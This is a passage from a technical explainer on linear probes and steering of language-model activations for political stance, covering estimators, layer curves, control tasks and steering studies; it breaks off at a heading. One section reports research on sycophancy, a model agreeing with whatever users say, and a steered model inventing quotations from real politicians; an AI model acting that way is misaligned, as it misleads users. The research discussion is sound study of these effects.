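The middle row sets λ to the average of the two variances. The stance direction, and any shift measured along it, depends on the estimator. If fine-tuning moved every activation by 1 along the first coordinate, the projection shift would be 0.89 along the mean difference but only 0.12 along the fully corrected direction.

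In real models, the disagreement ranges from negligible to almost complete. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions given by logistic regression and the mean difference. For compassion, the cosine between them averaged 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it averaged 0.94 in the Llama model and 0.80 in the Qwen model.

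Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied conflicts between developers and users with 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON, a data format, or in plain English. A program checked which instruction the model's answer followed, and the probes predicted this from activations at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corrected direction reached a peak balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) of 0.97, compared with 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.81 for the mean difference. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 0.50.

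Chance is too low a standard because the model resolves some conflicts the same way nearly every time. A classifier given only which instructions conflicted, how the prompt phrased them and which side gave each one reached 0.80. The best probe beat this baseline by 17 points, but the mean difference beat it by only one. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the mean difference did no better than the baseline. These figures don't support Balp-Straffon and colleagues' description of their probes as equally accurate. The corrected probe also didn't carry over well to new kinds of instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, its accuracy averaged 0.68 within a category of instructions and 0.50 across categories.

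In Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute cosine between the mean difference and the corrected direction was 0.022, averaged over layers. It was 0.069 between the mean difference and the logistic regression direction, and 0.296 between the corrected direction and the logistic regression direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

These cosines can be near zero even if the model represents the outcome in only one way. The mean difference and its corrected version can't be exactly perpendicular, but they can come close when the activations vary far more in some directions than in others. A cosine of 0.022 requires the largest variance to be at least 8,000 times the smallest, which is plausible in a language model. In one layer of Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues found a variance of 25,570 along the widest direction and 3.83 along the direction of their preferred ridge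 probe.

No estimator is best in every respect. Sadeghi and Becker tested the corrected family on truthfulness and sentiment in three models. With λ near the average within-class variance per dimension, the AUC on held-out examples was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But the mean difference is easier to reproduce. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fits each direction separately on two halves of the topics. For English text in one model, the cosine between the two halves was 0.86 for the mean difference and 0.52 for the logistic weights. In a second model the figures were 0.88 and 0.68. Reporting a projection shift along both kinds of direction takes very little extra work, and a shift that appears along only one needs an explanation.

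### Standardising and converting back

Some coordinates of an activation are hundreds of times larger than others. A penalty on the weights treats these coordinates unequally, since a small-valued coordinate needs a large weight to have the same effect on the score. Standardising removes the difference in scale. For each coordinate j, one subtracts the mean m_j and divides by the standard deviation s_j:

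x_j = (h_j − m_j)/s_j.

Both numbers must come from the training passages alone, and the same numbers then apply to every test passage.

The fitted weights v_j belong to the standardised coordinates. To get a probe that gives identical scores on raw activations, divide each weight by its standard deviation:

w_j = v_j/s_j,

and subtract Σ v_j m_j/s_j from the offset. Only after this step should one scale w to length one and call it the probe direction. Comparing weights before the conversion can be misleading, because two probes fitted on different passages will have slightly different standard deviations. When the directions come from two different models, one also has to decide whose standard deviations to use.

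A difference between activations converts back to raw units the other way, by multiplying by the standard deviations. In the example, dividing by the within-class standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 turns δ = (2, 1) into (1, 2). Treated as a difference between class means, (1, 2) converts back to (2, 1). Treated as probe weights, it converts to (0.5, 4), which is the corrected direction. A mean-difference probe on standardised activations therefore differs from one on raw activations. Standardising makes the full covariance correction here because the coordinates are uncorrelated. In a real model they are correlated, so standardising makes only part of the correction.

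In raw units, a few coordinates of the residual stream are so large that they can dominate a cosine. For one pair of models, Tsatsos's raw cosines between mean-difference directions ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts he held out, and he declined to interpret them.

The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. On raw activations, λ = 1 would be a very heavy penalty in Llama, pulling the direction close to the mean difference, and a negligible one in Gemma. They therefore report λ as a multiple of this average variance.

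### Why training accuracy means nothing

A linear rule in d dimensions has d weights and an offset, or d + 1 adjustable numbers. To fit n examples perfectly, it is enough to solve n equations,

w·h_i + b = y_i,

with y_i = +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations are independent and have a solution whatever the labels are. In a plane, general position means that three points don't lie on one line, and a straight line can then split them in any way one likes. With four points this fails. If opposite corners of a square share a label, no straight line separates the two labels.

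In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of up to 4,097 passages whose activations are in general position. The worked design trains on only 960, so a probe could reach 100% training accuracy even if the labels were random.

The mean difference can overfit too, even though it fits nothing to individual passages. Suppose 480 supporting and 480 opposing passages come from the same distribution, with equal variance in 4,096 independent directions. By chance, the two sample means will differ a little in every direction, and these differences add up. On the training passages, d′ would be about √(2·4096/480) ≈ 4.1 and the AUC about 0.998, but on new passages the AUC would be 0.5. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer directions, which weakens the effect without removing it.

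A probe can still overfit when it has only somewhat more training examples than dimensions. Emneby and colleagues probed Llama-2-7B for the birth years of named people, scaled to have a variance of one. They trained on 80% of 8,000 prompts, which gave them 6,400 examples for 4,096 dimensions. Ordinary least squares left 5% of the variance unexplained on the training prompts and 38% on the held-out prompts, a 7.6-fold increase. This is close to the factor of 7.7 given by the textbook approximation (n/(n − d))², which applies under ideal conditions with n examples and d dimensions. A ridge probe left 27% unexplained in training and 28% on the held-out prompts.

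The formula for the ridge weights explains the difference. In a finite sample, even a direction unrelated to the label has a small nonzero covariance with it. Dividing this covariance by the variance along the direction gives a chance weight of about σ_y/(σ_v√n), where n is the number of examples and σ_y and σ_v are the standard deviations of the label and of the activations along the direction. With 10,000 examples and σ_y = 1, a direction with σ_v = 1 gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with σ_v = 0.01 gets a weight of about 1. Without a penalty, chance weights are therefore largest where the activations vary least. Adding λ/n to the variance shrinks mainly these weights. Emneby and colleagues also found that unregularised directions fail when researchers intervene on them.

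The penalty needs to be chosen using data that the fit didn't use. In the worked design, one would try perhaps a dozen logarithmically spaced values and keep the one with the best AUC on the four selection topics. *RAPTOR* (2026) recommends this kind of tuning for logistic probes too, and treats the ratio of examples to dimensions as the main influence on held-out accuracy. Sometimes the exact value hardly matters. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for hallucinations, changing the penalty setting by a factor of 10,000 changed the AUC by at most 0.8%.

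A stable AUC doesn't guarantee a stable direction, since very different directions can separate the classes about equally well. This matters because a projection shift is measured along the probe's direction. A simple check is to fit a separate probe on each half of the training topics, convert both sets of weights to raw units and compute their cosine. If the cosine is low, the direction depends heavily on the choice of topics.

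### What to record

Anyone who wants to repeat the fit, or apply the same direction to the fine-tuned model later, needs:

- the exact model checkpoint, its numerical precision (16-bit or 4-bit, for example) and the library version;
- the full text of every prompt as the model received it, including any chat template and start token;
- the site, the layer number with its counting convention, and whether the activation had gone through the final normalisation;
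- the token position, the side of the padding and the method of pooling;
- every passage with its label, the holder of the stance, its topic and the part of the data it belongs to;
- the means and standard deviations used for standardising;
- the estimator, every penalty value tried, the rule for choosing among them and the random seeds;
- the final weights and offset in raw units, before scaling to length one;
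- the AUC and d′ on held-out topics, next to the text baselines and a run with shuffled labels;
- the cosine between directions fitted on two halves of the topics.

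## Reading probe accuracy across layers

A layer curve plots the scores of the same kind of probe fitted at every layer. Researchers use it to pick a layer for later measurements, which is fine if they pick the layer on separate data. They sometimes also use the curve to argue that a model computes a stance at a particular depth, but that claim needs evidence beyond the curve.

### 552 lawmakers and 1,024 heads

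The study of US lawmakers is the fullest example for political stance. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) wrote 552 prompts, one for each member of the 116th Congress and one for the president. Each prompt asked for a statement by the named politician and started the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The label was the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists estimate from votes on bills. It runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

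Kim and colleagues used three chat models with about seven billion parameters each: Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, which is itself a fine-tuned Llama 2. Each model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads. They fitted a separate ridge regression to the output of every head, so they had 1,024 probes per model. They split the lawmakers at random into two halves, trained on each half and tested on the other, then averaged the two Spearman correlations. A Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it is 1 if the probe puts the lawmakers in exactly the right order and about 0 if its order is random.

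| | Llama-2 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of the best head | 15 | 16 | 24 |
| Best linear probe | 0.854 | 0.846 | 0.861 |
| Best non-linear probe | 0.855 | 0.838 | 0.872 |
| Best probe, labels permuted at random | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.156 |
| Best probe, labels replaced by sin(10·score) | 0.551 | 0.534 | 0.558 |
| Average prediction of the 32 best heads | 0.870 | 0.864 | 0.885 |
| Same 32 heads, applied to news outlets | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.720 |

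The non-linear probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer. They did slightly better than the linear ones in Vicuna, slightly worse in Mistral and about the same in Llama-2. This supports the claim that the heads represent ideology linearly, although a non-linear probe is unlikely to learn a more complicated pattern from only 276 training examples.

Much of a correlation of 0.85 could come from the shortcut of telling the parties apart. Suppose the two parties are equal in size and don't overlap on the scale, which is close to true of recent Congresses. If a probe always separates the parties, its Spearman correlation is

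0.75 + 0.25·r,

where r is the rank correlation within each party. With a random order inside each party, the probe still scores 0.75. A score of 0.854 corresponds to an r of about 0.42, which is some knowledge of who is more conservative than their colleagues, but not a lot. Without a within-party correlation at every layer, the layer curve may mostly be a curve for party recognition.

Party probably also explains the result with the sine. Kim and colleagues tested whether the heads hold so much information that a linear probe could fit any systematic label. They replaced each score y with sin(10y), which completes about three cycles as y goes from −1 to 1, and the probes still reached about 0.55. But a Democrat at −0.4 gets a new label of 0.76 and a Republican at 0.5 gets −0.96, so the new labels still differ a good deal between the parties. The result is therefore weak evidence that the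 heads can support arbitrary functions of ideology.

The test on news outlets is more informative because outlets have no voting scores for the probes to recall. Kim and colleagues prompted the models for statements from 400 US outlets, such as Fox News and CNN, and applied the 32 best lawmaker probes without retraining. The predictions correlated at 0.720 to 0.798 with slant ratings from Ad Fontes Media, a company that has politically balanced panels rate articles. Vicuna had the highest score on lawmakers but the lowest on outlets, so a higher score on the training population doesn't guarantee better transfer. Transfer was weaker for 411 political parties around the world, where the Llama-2 probes reached a correlation of only 0.531. Correlations for individual countries ranged from above 0.9 in New Zealand and Australia to below zero in some others.

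Kim and colleagues conclude that the most predictive heads are mainly in the middle layers. This fits Llama-2 well, since nine of its ten best heads are in layers 14 to 18. It fits Vicuna less well, since six of its ten best are in layers 20 to 29. However, the top heads' scores differ very little. Vicuna's best head, in layer 24, has a correlation of 0.861, and its tenth best, in layer 14, has one of 0.849. The standard error of such a correlation with 552 people is about 0.01.

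### Steering early and late heads

Kim and colleagues also used the probes to steer the model. At every token the model generated, they took the probe's weights for each selected head, multiplied them by a factor α and by the standard deviation of that head's activations, and added the result to the head's output. They did this for nine issues, including abortion and gun control, and collected 1,134 short essays. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay from 1 to 7. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average of ten human raters, some from each party and some from neither.

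With 64 to 96 heads steered, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.607 in Llama-2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. The paper describes the rating scale in both directions, but its sample essays clearly show which way steering moved the slant. Llama-2's text called for immigration based on merit rather than on "socialism or globalism" at α = 20, and referred to "systemic injustices and inequalities" at α = −20. Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama-2's training data ended, with correlations of 0.479 and 0.470. When α was beyond ±30, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent.

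Steering heads in layers 1 to 21 gave a correlation of 0.540, while steering heads in layers 22 to 32 gave −0.022, or almost no effect. Llama-2's seventh-best head for decoding is in layer 26, with a score of 0.840, only 0.014 below the best. A probe can therefore decode ideology well from a head in a range of layers where steering barely changes the essay.

There are several possible reasons, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The late heads may only pick up what earlier layers put into the residual stream, in which case changing the heads' output doesn't change those earlier contributions. After a push at layer 26, only six layers remain to turn it into different words. Activations also grow with depth, so the same push may be small relative to the late residual stream.

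### A later peak in a newer model

The models in this study are small and date from 2023. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) did a similar head-by-head search in Llama-3.1-8B, which is newer and slightly larger. They trained classifiers on 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative texts. The best head, in layer 30 of 32, had an accuracy of 0.90, and heads in layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 also exceeded 0.80.

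Gurgurov and colleagues say this agrees with the lawmaker study, which they describe as finding political features in the middle to late layers. The agreement is loose, since Llama-2's best heads cluster around the middle of the network and the best one here is almost at the end. Their account of the probes doesn't mention a held-out set, but overfitting alone can't explain an accuracy of 0.90, because a probe with 128 weights would reach only about 0.59 on 2,560 texts with random labels. Differences in vocabulary between the liberal and conservative texts could explain a lot of it, and measuring how much would require a text-only baseline.

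The two studies differ in their inputs, models, labels and scores, all of which could change the layer where probe accuracy peaks. A lawmaker's prompt contains only a name, so the model has to recall the person's politics and carry that information to where it writes the statement. The texts in the second study already express an opinion. The layer where accuracy peaks in one study is therefore a poor guide to where to measure in another, even for the same topic.

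In the rest of the multilingual study, Gurgurov and colleagues gave seven models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test in 14 languages. Larger models tended to give more left-wing and libertarian answers. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along the difference between the mean activations for liberal and conservative texts. This moved its English answers in the intended direction, and the same English-derived vectors also moved its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. In Turkish, however, steering towards the liberal side at one strength raised the average number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8. A change in the test score is hard to interpret when about half of the answers are missing. The steering results are also little help in studying depth, because the steering covered 256 heads at once, which must come from at least eight layers.

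### What the shape of a curve can mean

The rest of the argument is easiest to follow for probes on the residual stream, with one activation per passage.

The first point on the curve is the embedding, before any layer has run. In Llama models, the embedding depends only on the token. If the researcher takes activations from the last token and every prompt ends in the same template token, the activations at this point are identical and the AUC must be 0.5. Any other value indicates a bug, such as a wrong token index. If the researcher instead averages over the passage's tokens, a probe on the embeddings works much like a classifier that counts words. A high AUC then means that the stance can be predicted from vocabulary alone, so the rest of the curve is weak evidence about what the model has computed.

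People are most tempted to read too much into a steep rise in accuracy. In the worked design, the label is whether the author wants more government in the economy. This depends on whether the passage approves of the proposal (a = +1 or −1) and whether the proposal would expand government (p = +1 or −1). The author wants more government exactly when a·p = +1.

Now suppose that by layer 6 the activations contain a along one direction and p along another. The four kinds of passage sit at the corners of a square, with the "more government" passages at opposite corners. No straight line can separate them from the rest, so a linear probe's accuracy stays near 50%. If layer 10 adds a component proportional to a·p, the linear probe's accuracy rises to nearly 100%. This rise shows that the stance has become linearly accessible. The information needed to work out the label was already present at layer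 6, where a non-linear probe would have succeeded.

In this made-up case, the rise in accuracy at layer 10 could mean that the model forms the stance there. But the curve would look the same if the model computed a·p at the passage's own words in layer 4 and an attention head in layer 10 then copied it to the last token, where the researcher records activations. The rise would then show only that the information had reached that position.

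Two extra measurements help to tell these cases apart. Plotting the curve at several token positions helps to identify a copied stance, which should be readable at an earlier layer somewhere else in the prompt. Adding a non-linear probe may detect a stance that is present but not yet linearly readable. Neither measurement shows that the model needs the computation, since even random, untrained layers made a label easier to read in Alain and Bengio's experiments.

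After a rise there is often a plateau, and the structure of the residual stream is enough to explain it. For a later layer m and an earlier layer ℓ,

u·h_m = u·h_ℓ + u·(everything added by layers ℓ+1 to m).

A probe can read the stance at layers that do nothing with it, because information already in the activations stays there unless later layers cancel it. Suppose that at layer 12 the class means are 2 apart along u and each class has a standard deviation of 1. Then d′ is 2 and the AUC is 0.92. Suppose also that the next ten layers add nothing related to the stance, but together add unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 1 along u. The means are still 2 apart, but the standard deviation grows to √2 and the AUC at layer 22 falls to 0.84. A new probe trained at layer 22 might do better by finding a direction with less of the unrelated variation.

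Applying the layer-12 probe unchanged to layer 22 tests whether the later layer represents the stance along the same direction. The direction is the same if the probe still works, and different if it fails but a new probe trained on layer 22 succeeds.

Individual head outputs don't accumulate in this way. Each head computes its output from the current residual stream, so probe accuracy on head outputs can fall and rise again from one layer to the next. A late head with high probe accuracy may just be copying information already in the stream.

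The peak of an accuracy curve is the layer where this type of probe, with this amount of data, best separates these examples, so it is a sensible place to measure. It doesn't show where the model computes the stance. When the curve is flat around the peak, a different sample of passages could easily move it by five layers.

A late fall in accuracy is just as ambiguous. The last layers may cancel the stance, or they may add so much information about the next word that the stance becomes harder to detect. The method can also cause the fall. If the researcher uses the same penalty λ at every layer while the activations grow, the probes at different depths aren't equally regularised. The last entry in the library's list may also have gone through the final normalisation. Kim and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000 for their best Llama-2 head and found that its score changed by less than 0.02.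 A check like this is worth making before concluding that a model has lost the stance.

### When every layer scores 100%

If a probe classifies all 100 test passages correctly at each of 32 layers, the accuracy curve is flat and can't show where the stance is located. The layers may still differ, because a probe with a true error rate of 3% would get a perfect score about one time in twenty. AUC saturates too, but plotting d′ or using harder passages can reveal the differences.

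Even then, the curve would show where the probe does well, and perhaps only a few of those layers matter to the model's behaviour. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found a layer-specific effect in models trained on both images and text. They removed the activations' component along the direction between the average visual and average textual representations while the models answered text-only questions. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a task about following directions by 27.6 percentage points. Accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6 points, so the removal hadn't simply damaged the model's performance in general. Removing the same direction at layer 20 changed the score on the directions task by less than a point, a difference between the layers that a saturated probe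 accuracy curve wouldn't show.

A weakness of the comparison is that the activations at layer 20 varied even less along this direction than along a random one, so there was hardly anything to remove. The model could have been encoding the same information along another direction by that layer.

Probe accuracy sometimes does peak at the layer where a direction has the largest causal effect. In Chameleon-7B, a probe for the same direction was most accurate at the layer where removing that direction did the most harm. BAGEL, which has separate pathways for interpreting and generating images, gave a different result. On the interpreting side, a probe limited to a single direction was 73% accurate, but removing that direction didn't selectively harm spatial reasoning. You can't tell from a layer curve which of these two cases you have.

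### Control tasks

A probe can also score well at a layer for reasons that have little to do with the property it is supposed to detect. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure one such reason, memorisation. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

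Control tasks were immediately useful for choosing probes. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on tagging and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8% on the same tasks. This is still a good argument for linear probes, because the network was much better at memorising but barely improved tagging.

Comparing layers by selectivity is more doubtful. These are the results for the same linear probe on three sets of activations:

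| Activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first ELMo layer has higher accuracy, but the second has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer can rely more on word identity, which is easier to decode there. That is plausible, but it means a layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to identify, without representing parts of speech any better. The probe is the same in all three rows, so its capacity to memorise hasn't changed, yet control accuracy drops by more than ten points. Control accuracy therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe. It's better to report both accuracies at every layer than only the difference.

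A control task needs something that recurs in both the training and test data. The lawmakers' names don't recur, so permuting their scores leaves the probes nothing to learn that applies to the test data. For stance data, the obvious choice is the topic. If the same topics, such as gun control, appear in both sets, one can assign each topic a random side and measure how well a probe learns the assignments. The worked design holds out whole topics, so memorising the sides of the training topics doesn't help on the test set, and the control should score at chance.

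Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adapt the idea to a different confound, token position, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They had models reason step by step, then copied each activation from the reasoning into a second run where the model was told to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the second run then gave the correct answer. Linear probes predicted this label with an average AUC of 0.836 at layer 29 of Llama-3.1-8B. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting the token's position.

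They used two controls to check how much of the probes' performance position could explain. The first gives all activations at the same position one random label, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the position. Probes trained on these labels had an AUC of 0.615. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's true success rate but makes the labels otherwise random. The AUC fell to 0.552, which is 0.284 below that of the real probes, so position explains only a small part of their performance.

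The second control is more useful for stance because it measures how accurately a probe could predict stance from the confound alone. Suppose 80% of the immigration texts in a natural collection are conservative and 80% of the climate texts are liberal. Shuffling the labels within each topic preserves those percentages, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels shows how well topic alone predicts stance. Labels can also be shuffled within sources or length bands. In matched pairs, every topic is split evenly, so the control's accuracy should be about 0.5.

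Mehrafarin and Konstas tested only three late layers per model, so their results don't show how probe scores change across the whole network. In Llama, the probes scored 0.819, 0.836 and 0.838 at layers 27, 29 and 31, while the shuffled control stayed between 0.551 and 0.552. Because the control barely changed, the objection to comparing layers by selectivity hardly applies here. The 0.002 difference between layers 29 and 31 was statistically significant (p = 0.024) but too small to justify preferring either layer.

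### The best of 32 layers

Most papers report the score at the best layer. This is a problem if that layer was chosen using the same test data, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

Suppose that the stance can't be decoded at all. Each of 32 probes guesses on 100 test passages, so its expected accuracy is 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the probes' errors are independent, the highest of the 32 scores will on average be about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean:

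50% + 2.07 × 5% ≈ 60%.

An accuracy of 60% at a layer chosen in advance would be fairly good evidence that the probe does better than chance, since a guessing probe has less than a 3% chance of scoring that high. But if we take the best of 32 independent guessing probes, the chance rises to about 60%.

Real layers aren't independent, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream and their probes tend to make the same mistakes. If the scores of any two layers have a correlation of 0.8, the expected best score falls to about 55%. Correlation reduces the bias without removing it, and it also makes a false peak look more convincing. When one layer scores well by chance, its neighbours do too, so the curve shows a smooth hump instead of a suspicious spike.

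The best probes in the lawmaker study scored 0.14 to 0.16 on permuted labels, probably because picking the best of 1,024 heads favors lucky scores. Kim and colleagues describe this as chance performance, although a typical useless probe would have a correlation of about zero. With 276 lawmakers in each half, the average of two chance correlations has a standard deviation of about 0.043. The best of 1,024 independent probes should be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero, or roughly 0.14. So 0.15 is the right baseline for the best head, but a head picked in advance should be compared with zero.

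Selection matters much less for the study's main finding. When the true score is around 0.85 and its standard error is about 0.01, picking the highest score inflates the result by a few hundredths at most. Selection doesn't inflate the results on news outlets, because Kim and colleagues had already chosen the 32 heads using the lawmakers. It does undermine any claim that a particular layer is special.

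Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias. In the worked design, the four selection topics determine the layer and the four test topics provide the score. If the stance isn't decodable, the chosen layer will average 50% on the test topics, even if it scored higher on the selection topics by chance. Recording the chosen layer in each of the five rotations helps show whether the choice is stable. If it varies between layer 12 and layer 25, the curve is probably flat over that range, and a layer near the middle is a safer choice than the one chosen in any single rotation.

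If there isn't enough data for a separate set, a permutation test can at least correct the comparison with chance. Each repetition swaps the labels in a random half of the matched pairs, refits the probes at all 32 layers, and records the best score. Repeating this a thousand times shows how often chance alone produces a best score as high as the real one. This accounts for the correlation between layers without estimating it. The reported accuracy is still too high, so it shouldn't be presented as an estimate of accuracy on new passages.

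| What the curve shows | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| High score on averaged embeddings | The words alone largely predict the label | The model has worked out the stance |
| Score other than chance on embeddings of an identical last token | There is an error in the procedure | Anything about the stance |
| Steep rise | The stance becomes easier to read linearly at this position | These layers form the stance |
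| Plateau | The stance stays readable | The later layers use it or keep recomputing it |
| Peak, confirmed on separate data | This is a good layer for measuring with this probe | The model decides here |
| Late fall | This probe does worse near the output | The model has discarded the stance |
| Perfect score at every layer | The test examples are separable everywhere | Any claim about location |
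| High score at a late head | The head's output carries the stance | Steering that head will change the answer |
| Higher selectivity at one layer | The gap between real and control scores is larger there | That layer represents the stance better |
| Best score, with the layer chosen on the same test data | Some layer may decode the stance, if a permutation test agrees | The accuracy to expect on new passages |

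## Testing whether the model uses the direction

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes. Besides steering and ablation, they can use activation patching, which replaces activations with those from another run.

### Steering

For steering, a hook at the chosen layer replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

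where v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. The remaining layers then run as usual. The researcher tries several positive and negative values of α, at the last token of the prompt or at every token the model generates, and records how the answers change.

The size of the push depends on both α and the length of v. If v is the difference between the class means, α = 1 moves the average opposing activation onto the average supporting one. If v is rescaled to length one and the mean projections are −1 and +1, the same push needs α = 2. Much larger pushes can create activations that no ordinary text would produce, so it helps to report α in units of the gap between the class means.

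Successful steering shows that later layers respond to a push along v, but they may not rely on v without the push. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output through a normally dormant pathway. Failed steering is also hard to interpret, because the push may have been too small or applied too late in the network.

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations disturbs the model, so a steering experiment needs a comparison with a random vector of the same length. A direction fitted to shuffled labels is a harder test, because the difference between two arbitrary groups of passages lies mostly along the directions in which activations vary most, while a random direction spreads evenly over all 4,096 dimensions. The researcher should also check that the answers remain coherent, and measure behaviours that the direction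 shouldn't affect, such as factual answers, refusals and opinions on other topics.

### A direction that suppressed agreement in general

Checking other behaviours exposed a problem with a direction meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user says. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct prompts in which the user states an opinion and asks the model, as a friend, whether it agrees. The study tested both sides of 25 topics separately, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. The steering vector was the mean activation at the last prompt token before disagreement, minus the mean at the same position before agreement.

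On held-out topics, the activations predicted agreement with an AUC of 0.81 at layer 8, 0.77 at layer 16 and 0.72 at layer 24. Steering had its largest effect at layer 8 and almost no effect at layer 24, even though the activations there still predicted agreement fairly well. The late heads in the lawmaker study showed the same pattern.

On seven topics, the model originally agreed with both sides most of the time. Steering at α = 2 reduced its average agreement on these topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. But Buchan found that steering also made the model agree less often with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, so the first result alone is not enough to call it a success. Agreement with correct statements fell by 14% in the main comparison, from a starting rate of 96%, and by 20% in a breakdown by category. Testing only false statements would not have revealed this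 problem, because the model already agreed with them less than 6% of the time.

The answers were still coherent at this strength, and at least 88% were valid. The real direction reduced sycophantic agreement by 74.6 points more than factual agreement, while for a random direction the difference was only 7.3 points. Since α = 2 is twice the distance between the class means, the result at α = 1 is a useful check. At α = 1, agreement was 33% on the sycophantic topics and 78% on the correct statements.

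Buchan concludes that the direction represents disagreement in general, and that some kinds of agreement are harder to shift with it than others. The reason for this difference is less clear. Sycophantic and factual agreement occupied different subspaces at layer 8, but the difference in topics could explain that. The steering direction overlapped about equally with both subspaces, so Buchan suspects that the cause is how the effect of steering spreads during generation.

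A simpler explanation is that agreement rates saturate, like the AUC. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a token before converting scores to probabilities. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 4 logits for the statement about cats and by 12 for the round Earth. At the study's sampling temperature of 0.9, the model outputs "yes" 99% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second. A push of 6 logits towards "no" reduces the first rate to 10% and leaves the second above 99%. The same push would therefore have very different effects on statements with nearly equal starting rates. Measuring logit differences as well as rates would test this explanation.

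The size of the side effect is also uncertain because the test used only six factual topics. In a separate experiment at α = 1, agreement with correct statements fell by only 3% with the same friendly prompt but by 30% with a neutral one. On Mistral-7B, steering reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of specificity.

The two-sided design works well for political stances. Suppose steering changes the logit difference between agreeing and disagreeing by Δ_A when the user supports rent control, and by Δ_B when the user opposes it. Then

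stance effect = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2

agreement effect = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2.

A direction for supporting rent control should make the model agree more with supporters and less with opponents. Buchan's direction lowered agreement with both sides on matters of taste, by 92% and 75%, as one would expect from a direction for agreement in general. A study that tests only one side can't tell whether a direction changes the model's stance or its general tendency to agree.

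### A partisan direction

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) looked for a partisan direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress from 2016 to 2023, each labeled with its author's party. Tam trained a logistic regression at each layer on the last token's activation. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 by layer 14, and changed little after that.

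Tam chose layer 18 for steering because the direction was stable there and many later layers remained to process the change. Projecting the two parties' tweets onto the probe direction separated them with an AUC of 0.945 (0.935 cross-validated) and a d′ of 1.94. The difference of class means gave an AUC of only 0.715, which Tam takes as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. Another possible explanation is that tweets vary a lot along the mean difference for reasons unrelated to party, which logistic regression can correct for.

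The probe could have benefited from recognising individual politicians' writing habits, unless the cross-validation kept each politician's tweets in the same fold. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. A text-only classifier would be a better baseline than these direct answers, because it would learn from labelled examples as the probe did, while the model answered without any.

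Tam then removed the direction or pushed along it, by 15% to 30% of the activation's length, while the model completed 150 prompts on contested issues. With a leftward push, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with text about insurance for every American. With a rightward push, it called the plan a nightmare for taxpayers. Some completions attributed invented quotations to real politicians whose views fit the text. Some answers to prompts without political content also changed. When asked where to move in the United States, the model listed cities such as Portland and Seattle under a leftward push, and Oklahoma City and Omaha under a rightward one. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no clear partisan change.

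The examples make it plausible that the direction affects political content, but they are less consistent than Tam's summary suggests. On repealing Obamacare, both pushes led to arguments against repeal. On adding justices to the Supreme Court, the leftward push led to the claim that this was a grave threat, and the rightward push led to the claim that a law for 13 justices would be constitutional. The table also has no unsteered completions, which are needed to tell what each push changed. One could estimate the size of the steering effect by having raters score completions for all 150 prompts without knowing the condition, and by including a random direction of the same length as a control.

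### Stance or answer token

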